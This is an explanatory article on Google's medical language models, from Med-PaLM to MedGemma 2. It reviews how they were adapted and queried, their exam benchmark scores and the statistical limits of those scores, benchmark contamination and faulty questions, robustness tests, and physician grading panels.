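# Med-PaLM, Med-Gemini and other proprietary medical language models: the published evidence on clinical performance and its limits

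## What Med-PaLM, Med-Gemini and their successors are

Med-PaLM, Med-PaLM 2, Med-Gemini and AMIE are medical AI systems that Google has developed since 2022. They answer health questions, interpret scans and patient records and, in AMIE's case, interview patients by text chat. Each is built on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and generates new text in response to a written input, called a prompt. Google presented Med-PaLM as the first AI system to pass a test of questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors must pass to practise in the United States.

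All four models are proprietary, and Google has not published their weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and store what a model has learned. PaLM, the model Med-PaLM is built on, has 540 billion of them. Outsiders can use these models only on Google's terms, if at all. They cannot rerun the published tests or search the training data for the test questions, so most of the evidence comes from papers that Google employees wrote.

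### The models in order

Med-PaLM came first, as a preprint in December 2022 and then in *Nature* in July 2023. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) adapted Flan-PaLM to answer the questions that ordinary people ask about their health. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google had already trained to follow instructions on many kinds of task. The paper also introduced MultiMedQA, a collection of seven medical question sets that Google has used ever since. Google Research's *Med-PaLM* page gives Med-PaLM's score on MedQA, the USMLE-style set in that collection, as 67.6%, but the paper reports that score for Flan-PaLM, before the medical adaptation. Singhal and colleagues made Med-PaLM to write better long answers and ran only a preliminary check of its exam performance.

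Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March 2023. *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the full account of the model, appeared in *Nature Medicine* 22 months later, in January 2025. By then Google had moved its research to another generation of models. Such publication delays are a recurring problem in this literature. Med-PaLM M, also from 2023, extended the line to images. Google built it on PaLM-E, a model that accepts images as well as text, and intended it to handle X-rays, mammograms, skin and retina photographs, pathology slides, health records and genomic data.

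AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) followed in January 2024. It conducts a diagnostic conversation, so it has to ask questions as well as answer them. Its developers tested it against primary care physicians in consultations with actors playing patients.

Med-Gemini, a family of models, followed in two papers in April and May 2024. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024) wrote that they tuned each variant for its own task and were not trying to build one generalist medical system. Corrado and Barral (2024), in *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini*, introduced three more variants from the second paper. A result for "Med-Gemini" therefore applies to the model in one row of this table and is weak evidence about the others.

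| Variant | Google model underneath | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Med-Gemini-M 1.0 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Summaries of medical notes, referral letters |
| Med-Gemini-L 1.0 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Hard reasoning with web search; the MedQA record |
| Med-Gemini-M 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Images, video, long patient records |
| Med-Gemini-S 1.0 | Gemini 1.0 Nano | Raw electrocardiogram signals |
| Med-Gemini-2D | Gemini family | X-rays, pathology slides and other flat images |
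| Med-Gemini-3D | Gemini family | Reports on volumetric scans such as head CT |
| Med-Gemini-Polygenic | Gemini family | Disease risk from genomic data |

Google kept the first Med-PaLM to itself and its research partners. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues cited the safety implications of unmonitored use in medical settings. In the Med-PaLM 2 paper, they repeated that reason and added intellectual property and commercial viability. Med-PaLM 2 is the only one of these models that customers could buy, as a product called MedLM. Google has presented Med-PaLM M and AMIE as research. Corrado and Barral described Med-Gemini as "not a product offering available for commercial use", but organisations could fill in a form to become research partners.

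### How Google adapted general models to medicine

PaLM had already learned a great deal of medicine from web pages, Wikipedia and books, so adapting it to make Med-PaLM meant changing how it used that material. Adjusting all 540 billion weights takes a great deal of computing, and clinicians' time for writing examples is scarce. Singhal and colleagues therefore froze the weights and trained only a small table of numbers that goes in front of every input. The table has p rows and e columns, where e is the length of the list of numbers by which the model represents one fragment of text. They called the method instruction prompt tuning.

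The table starts with random values. Training adjusts only the table, to minimize −log P(answer | table, written instructions, question), which makes a good clinician's answer more probable. The trained table works like a prompt made of numbers that correspond to no particular words. The ordinary written instructions, a few worked examples and the question follow it.

Five clinicians in the US and the UK wrote the good answers, replying to questions sampled from MultiMedQA's consumer sets. They discarded any question they felt they could not answer ideally, which left 65 examples. So few examples probably taught the model little new medicine, and Singhal and colleagues concluded from their preliminary exam comparison that the tuning had not affected its underlying clinical knowledge. The examples could still show the model how complete an answer should be and what to warn about. The clinicians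 who later graded the model's answers found far fewer omissions than before the tuning, but slightly more wrong or irrelevant content.

Google built Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning PaLM 2, which means training it further in a way that adjusts the model's own weights. The training data came from the training portions of five MultiMedQA datasets. Two contain exam questions (MedQA and MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams), and three contain consumer questions. Singhal and colleagues first mixed the datasets in proportion to their size, then gave extra weight to those with more high-quality, varied examples. They call the result the unified model.

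Google also trained a variant of Med-PaLM 2 on exam questions alone, and that variant achieved the model's best-known score, 86.5% on MedQA. The unified model, which was tuned for consumers' questions, reached 85.4%. The gap is small, but the best-known exam score and physician ratings describe different models under one name. Fine-tuning on an exam's training questions may also teach a model the exam's format as well as its content, and its score on the test questions doesn't show how much each contributed.

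Med-Gemini's developers wanted the model to reason with current information from the web, and here MedQA was a poor teacher, because it supplies the correct letter for each question and no explanation. Having experts write out their reasoning, with searches, for thousands of questions would have been slow. Saab and colleagues had the model generate the explanations instead, a method called self-training, which they modelled on the earlier work on AMIE. The loop runs like this:

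1. For each training question, the model generates search queries, and a search engine returns results.
2. The model generates two explanations, one with the results in its prompt and one without. Five expert demonstrations of each type, written by hand, show it the style.
3. The developers discard every explanation that ends in the wrong answer.
4. They fine-tune the model on the rest, use the improved model to generate new explanations, and repeat until performance stops rising.

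To this they added 260 long answers by experts to consumer questions and 65 summaries of hospital notes that clinicians had written.

The weak point is the third step, which checks an explanation's final answer but not its reasoning. In one example from the paper, a 20-year-old woman has heavy periods, bruises easily and has a partial thromboplastin time (PTT, a measure of clotting) of 43 seconds. The generated explanation describes her PTT as prolonged and correctly concludes that she has von Willebrand disease. But the search result in the same prompt gives a reference range of 60 to 70 seconds for the PTT and 30 to 40 for a related test, the activated PTT. By these ranges, 43 seconds is prolonged only if the question refers to the activated test. It probably does, but the explanation never addresses this, and it still passed the filter and became training data.

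Google may be moving away from this kind of medical adaptation. The version of AMIE it tested with real patients in a Boston clinic in 2025 ran on Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, without medical fine-tuning. The 2024 version of AMIE was a different system, so results for one may not hold for the other.

### Techniques at answer time

A model's score also depends on the method used to query it. Self-consistency and ensemble refinement both start from chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt include step-by-step explanations and the model writes its own explanation before answering. Because the sampling is partly random, the same question can produce a different explanation, and a different answer, each time.

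Self-consistency uses that randomness. The operators ask the model the same question 11 times, ignore the explanations and take the most frequent answer. If several lines of reasoning lead to the right choice while the errors scatter, the vote filters out the errors. Singhal and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting alone did not improve Flan-PaLM's scores on exam sets, but adding the vote raised its MedQA score by more than 7 points. The vote lowered its score on PubMedQA, where the model must answer yes, no or maybe from a research abstract.

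The size of the majority is also informative. In one experiment, the same team sampled 41 answers per question and set aside the questions on which the samples disagreed most. With 45% of the questions set aside, the model got 82.5% of the rest right. Knowing the level of agreement could be more useful to a doctor than a few points of overall accuracy, since it gives some indication of when to look elsewhere.

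Ensemble refinement, which Singhal and colleagues introduced with Med-PaLM 2, replaces the simple vote with a two-stage process. The model first generates 11 drafts, each with an explanation and an answer. It is then given the question and all 11 drafts, and generates a refined explanation and answer. The team ran this second stage 33 times and took the most frequent answer. Seeing all the drafts might let the model adopt a better-argued minority answer, which a simple vote would discard.

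That makes 44 generations for each multiple-choice question in Med-PaLM 2's exam results. The team used the method only on multiple-choice questions because it takes so much computation. For the long answers to consumer questions that physicians graded, the model generated each answer in a single pass with the randomness turned off.

Chain of retrieval was for harder material, questions that specialists at Stanford had sent to a consultation service while treating patients. Its purpose is to tie the answer to sources. It has six steps:

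1. Med-PaLM 2 generates an initial answer from the question alone.
2. The model splits that answer into individual claims.
3. It generates search queries for checking the claims.
4. Google Search returns relevant studies and websites.
5. The model summarises each document separately.
6. The model generates a final answer from the question and the summaries.

The prompt for step 6 leaves out the initial answer. Singhal and colleagues found this important because a model given its initial answer tends to repeat it whatever the documents contain. The initial answer is therefore used only to decide what to search for. This protects the final answer from errors in the initial one, but perhaps less well from gaps, since a treatment that the initial answer never mentions yields no claim and no query.

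Med-Gemini's method, uncertainty-guided search, combines voting with search. The model generates several reasoning paths, and the system measures their disagreement with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of paths that chose option i. H is about 0.47 if nine of ten paths choose A and one chooses B, and 1 if they split five to five. If H is below a set threshold, the system uses the majority answer. If H is above it, the model receives its conflicting responses and generates three search queries that might resolve the conflict, and the system adds the search results to the prompt for another round. Saab and colleagues ran four rounds on MedQA and one on their other text benchmarks.

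### MedLM and MedGemma

In December 2023, Google turned Med-PaLM 2 into a product called MedLM. It consisted of two models, a larger one for complex tasks and a medium-sized one that customers could adapt and run at scale. Both were available to US customers through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for machine learning. Tech Observer's *Google launches MedLM new gen AI platform for healthcare industry* names two early users: the hospital company HCA Healthcare, for documentation in emergency departments, and Augmedix, which makes software for drafting medical notes and had been using Med-PaLM 2. Google had tuned MedLM further for particular uses such as drafting summaries, so the published Med-PaLM 2 results are for a closely related model, not MedLM itself.

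MedLM seems to have lasted less than two years. According to a reply in the Google Cloud community forum thread *Using MedLM with google-genai lib*, Google had deprecated the model and would end access on 29 September 2025. Google Research's Med-PaLM page still describes MedLM as available to cloud customers, which is out of date. With MedLM gone, outsiders cannot buy access to any model in the Med-PaLM line.

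MedGemma, a set of medical models that Google released in May 2025, has taken its place. The models build on Gemma 3, Google's family of small open models, and anyone can download them, including the weights, after accepting the terms. Google Research's *MedGemma* announcement explains that developers keep control over privacy, infrastructure and modifications, which is an advantage for a hospital that may not send records to an outside server. Four months before the release, the Med-PaLM 2 paper had cited unmonitored medical use as a reason for keeping weights private. MedGemma's licence allows research and commercial use but no direct diagnosis or treatment without regulatory approval, as The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma, an open source AI model suite for medical applications* reports, though Google has no obvious way to check compliance on other people's computers.

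MedGemma 1.5, a January 2026 update, added support for CT and MRI volumes, whole pathology slides and comparisons of chest X-rays over time. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes these capabilities in detail. Mohta and Golden (2026) announced the current generation in *Introducing MedGemma 2* on 3 December 2026.

MedGemma 2 builds on Gemma 4 and comes in two sizes. Faisal (2026), in *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*, describes a larger model for hospital servers, with 25.2 billion weights of which 3.8 billion are active for each token, and a smaller one for laptops and phones. Both can use outside tools to query databases for a patient's history, compute clinical scores with code they write, and cite passages from guidelines. On MedAgentBench, a test of such tool use, Google measured 86.3% for the larger model and 81.3% for the Gemma 4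 model of the same size. This five-point gain from medical training is modest, which fits with Google's decision to leave such training out of the 2025 AMIE.

According to Redacción Médica's *MedGemma 2* (2026), the small model answers 82.3% of MedQA questions correctly, up from 69.1% for its predecessor and about four points below Med-PaLM 2's best score. Google has published no accuracy figures for the compressed version that runs offline on a phone, which a clinic without an internet connection would use. Google says clinicians need to supervise and verify clinical tools built on either size of the model.

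Any university can test MedGemma and publish results that another university can check by repeating the test, which nobody outside Google can do with Med-Gemini. However, MedGemma's results reveal little about Google's closed medical models, because MedGemma is a different model.

### Terms for reading the evidence

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that different models' scores can be compared. The MedQA benchmark, for example, has 1,273 test questions. The comparison is no longer valid if a model's training data included the questions, a problem known as overlap or contamination.

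A benchmark score comes from a limited number of questions, and a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different score. The 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. When a model gets a share p of n questions right, the interval extends roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) to either side of p, so it narrows as n grows. Singhal and colleagues report that Med-PaLM 2 scored 92.0% on 100 medical genetics questions, with an interval from 84.8% to 96.5%, and 72.3% on the 4,183 questions of MedMCQA, with an interval from 70.9% to 73.6%. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 97.0% on the genetics set, a lead of only five questions. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were included, not for how much they differ from what patients ask.

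Many of the studies rely on people to judge answers. Blinding these graders, so that they do not know who or what produced an answer, keeps enthusiasm for AI or distrust of it from biasing the grades. In the Med-PaLM 2 study, the graders were blinded, saw paired answers in random order and never graded their own writing. However, the model's answers were typically more than twice as long as the physicians', so a grader might well learn to tell them apart by style.

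A control group is the set of patients or clinicians who go without what is being tested, and it shows what would have happened anyway. Ideally, researchers assign people to groups at random, because then the groups should differ only by luck and by the treatment. When a doctor's habits with an AI tool could carry over from one patient to the next, researchers may randomise whole groups instead, such as all the patients of one clinician. This is called a cluster-randomised trial.

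Comparing a model's written answers with physicians' answers is a weaker design, and the results depend heavily on the task the physicians were given. In the Med-PaLM studies, the physicians had unlimited time and could look things up, but they wrote for an imagined reader of average reading ability, without a specific patient or clinical situation in mind, which is seldom how doctors work.

Medical evidence also differs in how close it comes to what patients care about. Exam questions are the furthest away because the question writer has already gathered the relevant facts, left out most of the irrelevant ones and made sure that one answer is best. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that answering such questions is easier than taking a patient's history and deciding what to do. Written answers graded by physicians are a step closer because the model has no options to choose from,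 but the grade is still an opinion about a text. In a consultation with an actor, the model has to find the facts by asking questions, but the actor is not ill and the script sets the diagnosis.

Studies with real patients can show whether a system is workable and whether supervising doctors have to step in, but without a control group they cannot show that patients are better off. A randomised trial can show this if it measures patient outcomes, such as recovery, complications and death. These outcomes are the most important evidence, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and trials of AI tools often measure clinicians' decisions or time spent on paperwork instead. Many of the complaints that people bring to a family doctor clear up whatever the doctor does, so a trial may need thousands of patients to detect whether a tool helps or harms them.

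## Scores on medical exam questions

Google's papers introducing Med-PaLM, Med-PaLM 2 and Med-Gemini each report a MedQA score in the abstract. Exam scores are common mostly because they are cheap to produce, since grading with an answer key avoids paying physicians to do it. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) spent less than $9 running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 3,076 questions from four sets.

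### The four question sets

MedQA's questions typically describe one patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step in care. For example, the question about the woman with heavy periods, which Google used to train Med-Gemini, includes her symptoms, PTT and vital signs, an unremarkable examination, a platelet count of 200,000, a prothrombin time (a second measure of clotting) of 12 seconds and the fact that her mother also bruises easily. The options are haemophilia A, lupus anticoagulant, protein C deficiency and von Willebrand disease.

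The answer is von Willebrand disease, the most common inherited bleeding disorder. But a student who knew little about it could still choose it by ruling out the other options, because haemophilia A is unlikely in a woman and the other two conditions tend to cause clots, not bleeding.

MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams. They usually test a single fact from one of 21 subjects and don't describe a patient. The answers to the official test set are secret, so researchers generally use the 4,183 validation questions, whose answers are public.

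PubMedQA tests reading more than memory. The model is given a study's abstract without its conclusions and has to answer the study's research question with yes, no or maybe. One of the 500 test questions is whether the Barthel index, a score of how well someone manages everyday tasks, is enough by itself to measure outcome after a stroke.

The last group comes from Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. MultiMedQA uses six of these subjects: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college biology, college medicine, medical genetics and professional medicine. The sets are small, from 100 questions on genetics to 272 on professional medicine.

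### The rise on MedQA

Random guessing would score 25% on MedQA's four-option questions, and researchers usually take 60% as the pass mark. In late 2022 the best published score was 50.3%, from PubMedGPT, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on biomedical abstracts and papers. Scores have risen quickly since then.

| Model | Date | MedQA score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | December 2022 | 67.6% | Majority vote of 11 answers |
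| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 81.4% | Five worked examples in the prompt |
| GPT-4-base | April 2023 | 86.1% | Same prompt; not the version OpenAI sold |
| Med-PaLM 2, unified model | 2023 | 85.4% | Ensemble refinement |
| Med-PaLM 2, exam variant | 2023 | 86.5% | Fine-tuned on MedQA alone |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt | 2023 | 90.2% | Elaborate prompting |
| Med-Gemini-L 1.0 | April 2024 | 87.2% | No web search |
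| Med-Gemini-L 1.0 | April 2024 | 91.1% | Four rounds of web search |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus | September 2026 | 94.7% | One plain prompt for all models |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | October 2026 | 96.9% | "Low" configuration |

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports the top score, with GPT-6.1 Sol answering 1,233 of all 1,273 test questions correctly. This was the best of many configurations, so luck probably raised the score a little. Still, GPT-6.1 Sol got only 40 questions wrong, compared with more than 400 for Flan-PaLM.

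The 2026 models at the top of the table are general-purpose. Medical training still helps smaller models. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured 92.0% for the 27-billion-weight MedGemma without web search, about level with Med-Gemini's record. High scores aren't limited to American-style questions. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports scores between 95.6% and 97.2% for four general-purpose models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4) on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. Some of those questions came from the 2025 exam, which had had less time to spread online than MedQA, a dataset public since 2021.

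Scores on other question sets have risen less. On MedMCQA, Flan-PaLM scored 57.6% and Med-PaLM 2 scored 72.3%. The best 2026 score is 83.8%, on a sample of 1,000 questions, and human experts score 90%. On PubMedQA, Flan-PaLM scored 79.0% in 2022, and the best model that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested in 2026 scored 81.6%. MedQA, on which human experts score 87%, is the only one of the three sets where the best models clearly outperform them.

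MedQA also has fewer and fewer questions that distinguish one model from another. All twelve models in the main comparison by Nananukul and Kejriwal answered the same 668 of the 1,273 questions correctly, and the twelve included Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that scored only 67.5% overall. The scores of two leading models now differ by a few dozen questions at most. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes such benchmarks as an early signal that researchers increasingly consider insufficient for judging clinical readiness.

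### How much the score depends on the set-up

The 1.1-point gap between the two versions of Med-PaLM 2 is small compared with the effects that other choices of test and model can have. Flan-PaLM's MedQA score fell from 67.6% to 62.0% on a harder version of the test with five options per question. The production version of GPT-4 scored 4.7 points below GPT-4-base, which had not been trained in the same way to behave as a helpful assistant.

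The effect of prompting is clearest on PubMedQA. The unified Med-PaLM 2 scored 75.0% with ensemble refinement. Singhal and colleagues then tried further prompts on separate development questions, and the model's test score rose to 79.8% with a single answer per question and 81.8% with a vote among 11 answers. The model and the 500 test questions were the same, yet the score rose by nearly seven points. Tuning prompts on development questions is legitimate, but two published scores can differ because one team worked harder on its prompts.

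Scores also depend on the question bank. Nananukul and Kejriwal added MedBullets, a set of 303 clinical cases written for people preparing for the later parts of the USMLE. Every model scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on it than on MedQA. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, fell from 94.7% to 89.1%. MedBullets may be harder, but there is no human baseline to check this against.

Chance also affects the scores. For the 86.5% score on 1,273 questions, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is 1.96 × √(0.865 × 0.135 / 1,273), or about 0.019, so the interval runs from about 84.6% to 88.4%. Singhal and colleagues used an exact method instead of this approximation and got 84.5% to 88.3%. For GPT-4-base, which scored 86.1%, they give almost the same interval, 84.1% to 88.0%.

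Med-PaLM 2 answered 1,101 MedQA questions correctly and GPT-4-base answered 1,096, a difference of five. Even if those five were the only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, one of two equally good models would get all five by chance one time in 16, which misses the usual one-in-20 threshold for statistical significance. The models surely disagreed on far more than five questions, which makes a lead of five even more likely to arise by chance. The MedQA results therefore cannot show which model was better.

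By the same arithmetic, Med-Gemini's lead of about 59 questions over Med-PaLM 2 is too large to be chance, but its lead of about a dozen over GPT-4 with Medprompt may well be. In the 2026 comparison, the four leading models had overlapping intervals on every set, and Nananukul and Kejriwal declined to rank them against each other.

### Overlap with the training data

Google could search PaLM 2's training corpus for overlap with the exam questions. Singhal and colleagues counted a question as overlapping if the whole question, or 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in any document in the corpus. A 512-character match is roughly 80 or 90 words long, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. They then compared Med-PaLM 2's accuracy on questions with and without overlap.

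| Question set | Overlapping questions | Accuracy without overlap | Accuracy with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 12 of 1,273 (0.9%) | 85.3% | 91.7% |
| PubMedQA | 6 of 500 (1.2%) | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| MedMCQA | 893 of 4,183 (21.4%) | 70.5% | 75.0% |
| MMLU medical genetics | 48 of 100 (48.0%) | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| MMLU college medicine | 47 of 173 (27.2%) | 78.6% | 91.5% |

The model did better on the overlapping questions in six of the nine sets, but the difference was statistically significant only for MedMCQA, at 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 7.7). Multiplying the difference in accuracy by the share of overlapping questions gives the effect on the whole score, which is about one point for MedMCQA (0.214 × 4.6) and less than a tenth of a point for MedQA. The team repeated the search with 120-character stretches, which raised the overlap to 11.15% for MedQA and 56% for medical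 genetics, and again found a significant difference in only one set.

By this measure, overlap had little effect on Med-PaLM 2's scores, but most of the sets had too few overlapping questions to detect a difference. In college medicine, the gap was 12.9 points, almost three times the gap in MedMCQA, but it narrowly missed significance because it was based on 47 overlapping questions. MedQA had only 12 overlapping questions, and the model got 11 right.

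The method also could not determine whether a matching document contained the answer. Singhal and colleagues found answers in too many formats to search for them reliably. Some documents might contain only the question, which would dilute the measured benefit of overlap. If, say, only a quarter of the 893 overlapping MedMCQA questions appeared with their answers, and only those helped, the benefit on them would be about 18 points instead of 4.6. The effect on the whole score would still be about one point. A search for identical text also misses paraphrased or translated questions.

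Med-Gemini searches the web during the test, so it could also have found the answers there. MedQA's questions have been online for years, and a search for the details of a case could return the question and its answer. Med-Gemini's score rose from 87.2% to 91.1% over four rounds of search, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the model found relevant guidelines or the answers themselves.

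Nananukul and Kejriwal had no access to the models' training data, so they probed it indirectly. They showed each model only the four options of a question and asked it to write the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the result matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded most often, on 26.8% of the questions, followed by GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%. The weakest model succeeded on 9.3%.

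This probe can overcount memorized questions. Given the answer options haemophilia A, lupus anticoagulant, protein C deficiency and von Willebrand disease, a good student could probably invent a case of unexplained bleeding without having seen the original. The probe can also undercount, since a model may remember a question that it cannot reproduce from its options. Accuracy averaged 88.4% on the questions that a model could reconstruct and 81.0% on the others. Some of that difference must arise because some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct.

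The models still answered 81.0% of the unfamiliar questions correctly. For every model, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but couldn't reconstruct. When only the larger of a company's two models got a question right, that model was less likely than average to be able to reconstruct it. Memorization seems to add a few points to the score, but it doesn't appear to account for most of it.

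### Faults in the questions

Some MedQA test questions are faulty. Saab and colleagues had at least three US physicians answer each question in the test set again, check the official answer and note any missing information. They then simulated committees of three raters and counted a question as faulty if the committee was unanimous. On average, 3.8% of the questions lacked information, such as a figure that the text refers to, 2.9% probably had the wrong answer in the key and 0.7% had more than one defensible answer. In total, 7.4% were faulty, or about 94 of the 1,273 questions.

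Med-Gemini made a disproportionate share of its mistakes on these questions, and its repeated answers to them also tended to vary more. Excluding the questions that lacked information or had a wrong answer key raised its score from 91.1% to 91.8%. Letting a majority of the committee exclude a question removed up to 20.9% of the test, which is the most widely used medical benchmark, and raised the score to 92.9%.

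GPT-6.1 Sol missed 40 MedQA questions, fewer than half of the 94 or so that physicians judged unfit. It must have matched the answer key on at least about 54 questions with missing information, a doubtful key or several good answers. Often that is harmless, since a question may be answerable without its missing figure. But a model could also match a wrong key by having learned it. This would show up in gains near the top of the scale, so a score of 100% would be worrying.

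PubMedQA has a different problem, in that its answers are open to disagreement. A single human rater scores 78.0%, which Singhal and colleagues suggested in 2023 could be a ceiling for the task. Results over the three years since have mostly supported this. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, measured 78.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The model answered "maybe" to only 14 of the 55 questions whose keyed answer is "maybe". On the Barthel index question, the keyed answer is "yes", but all twelve models that Nananukul and Kejriwal compared answered "no".

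Those two researchers found 107 questions across their four sets that all twelve models missed. On 94 of them, at least eight models chose the same wrong option. They sorted most of these into three kinds: MedMCQA questions with garbled options, questions whose natural reading favours the models' answer, and PubMedQA questions that depend on the distinction between "yes" and "maybe". Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model they used as an auditor, judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. No clinician has judged these questions, and models trained on the same web pages can make the same mistake. Removing the doubtful questions did not change the order of the models, so bad keys distort the scores more than the ranking.

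### Altering the questions

If a model scores well because it understands the medicine, small changes to a question shouldn't affect its score much. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the correct option in 100 sampled MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer for 68 of them. Six models then answered those 68 questions in both forms, writing out their reasoning each time.

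Every model did worse on the altered form. DeepSeek-R1 fell 8.8 points, from 92.6% to 83.8%, and OpenAI's o3-mini fell 16.2 points. These were the only two models in the group trained to reason at length before answering. Llama 3.3 70B fell the most, from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26.5 and 36.8 points, but the article's text and table don't match on which of the three lost how much. With 68 questions, the size of each drop is uncertain (DeepSeek-R1's could be anywhere from 2.7 to 18.9 points), but scores clearly fell.

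Bedi and colleagues took the drop as a sign of pattern matching, arguing that the clinical reasoning is the same in both forms. This seems too strong. A model can choose von Willebrand disease from the original list just by finding it more plausible than the other three options, but to choose "none" it has to rule out every remaining option, which is harder and probably harder for physicians too. The study didn't test physicians on the altered questions, so nobody knows how much their scores would have dropped. A model may also avoid "none" because it is seldom the answer to exam questions.

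Newer models do much better on this test. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, ran a version of it on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models scored 92% to 96% on 100 MedQA questions in their original form. When the correct option was replaced with a "none" option, they chose "none" 82% to 94% of the time, a drop of 2 to 10 points. On a larger set of 300 questions, they picked a wrong option 8% to 16% of the time. Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so these models were not relying on the position of the right answer.

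The two studies are not directly comparable. Afrasyab's prompt told the models that one option might say the answer was not listed, and that they should choose it if appropriate, which probably helped. But Afrasyab deleted the correct options by a fixed rule and did not limit the test to questions a clinician had approved. In some questions, a second-best option may have become a reasonable answer, but choosing it would still count as an error. On 200 MedMCQA questions, which are more loosely worded, the same models picked a wrong option 25% to 41% of the time.

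Removing the options altogether has a much larger effect, even on current models. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave their twelve models the questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets without the choices and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the written answers against the key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 points. A licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 of the grades and agreed with 49.

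Some of this drop is an artefact of questions that depend on their answer options. One MedMCQA question, for example, asks for the true statement about a lower second baby molar. Many statements about that tooth are true, so without the options even an expert dentist would be unlikely to write the one in the answer key. Such questions can't explain the whole drop, because scores typically also fell by around 28 points on MedBullets, which consists of clinical cases.

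Memorisation of the questions doesn't explain the drop well either. On questions that a model could reconstruct, accuracy fell from 88.4% with the options to 62.9% without them, a loss of 25.5 points. On the rest it fell from 81.0% to 48.4%, a loss of 32.6 points. If the models had mainly been recalling question and answer together, one would expect most of the loss to come from the familiar questions. It is more likely that the options help a model recognise an answer it would not have produced, or rule out those that don't fit. Patients' problems don't come with four possible answers, so accuracy without the options is probably more relevant to most clinical uses.

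Another weakness appears when a question has no answer. MetaMedQA combines MedQA questions with altered ones, malformed ones and 100 about an organ that doesn't exist, and adds the options "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave its 1,373 questions to GPT-6 Sol in September 2026. The model scored 82.7% overall, but it chose "I don't know or cannot answer" on only about 14 (8.6%) of the 162 questions for which that was the correct option.

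The other 148 account for well over half of its 237 errors, and it scored about 93% on everything else. It gave a probability of at least 0.9 for 180 of the 237 wrong answers, so its stated confidence was little help in spotting them. So models have become much better at picking a good answer since 2022, but have improved less at identifying questions that don't have one.

It is unclear how Google's closed medical models would do on any of these altered tests. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, the two specialised models, both versions of MedGemma, lost the most when the answer options were removed, at 37.6 and 40.0 points. The researchers suggest that medical training makes a model rely more on the options. That is plausible, since the training often consists of multiple-choice questions, but the evidence comes from only two closely related models, and two general-purpose models lost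 more than they did on the MedBullets questions. The same concern applies to Med-PaLM 2 and Med-Gemini, which also learned from MedQA's training questions.

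## Physician panels that grade written answers

Without answer options, exam questions are harder for models. They are also harder to grade, because there is no letter to match. Someone who types "Is blood in phlegm serious?" into a search engine wants a few sentences of advice, and many different answers would be acceptable. For both Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2, Google had physicians write answers to questions like this one and had a panel of physicians grade them alongside the model's answers.

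### How a panel works

Singhal and colleagues tested the first Med-PaLM on 140 questions, 100 from HealthSearchQA and 20 each from LiveQA and MedicationQA. Google compiled HealthSearchQA, which holds 3,173 questions that a search engine displayed to people who had typed in a condition or symptom. LiveQA consists of questions the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine, and MedicationQA consists of consumers' questions about drugs, such as how Valium affects the brain. Med-PaLM's training examples included none of the 140 questions.

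Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a panel of clinicians answered the same questions. A different panel of clinicians then graded all three sets of answers without knowing who or what had written them.

The team wrote the grading form after interviews and focus groups with clinicians in the UK, the US and India. Three clinicians tested a draft on batches of 25 answers, and the team rewrote the instructions until the clinicians' grades converged. The form has twelve questions. Graders mark whether the answer agrees with the scientific consensus, contradicts it or addresses a matter with no consensus. They also mark whether it contains anything it shouldn't, whether it leaves out anything important and whether any of it is wrong for a particular group of patients, such as one sex. Reading comprehension, recall of medical knowledge and reasoning get two questions each, one about signs of success and one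 about signs of failure, because a long answer can contain both.

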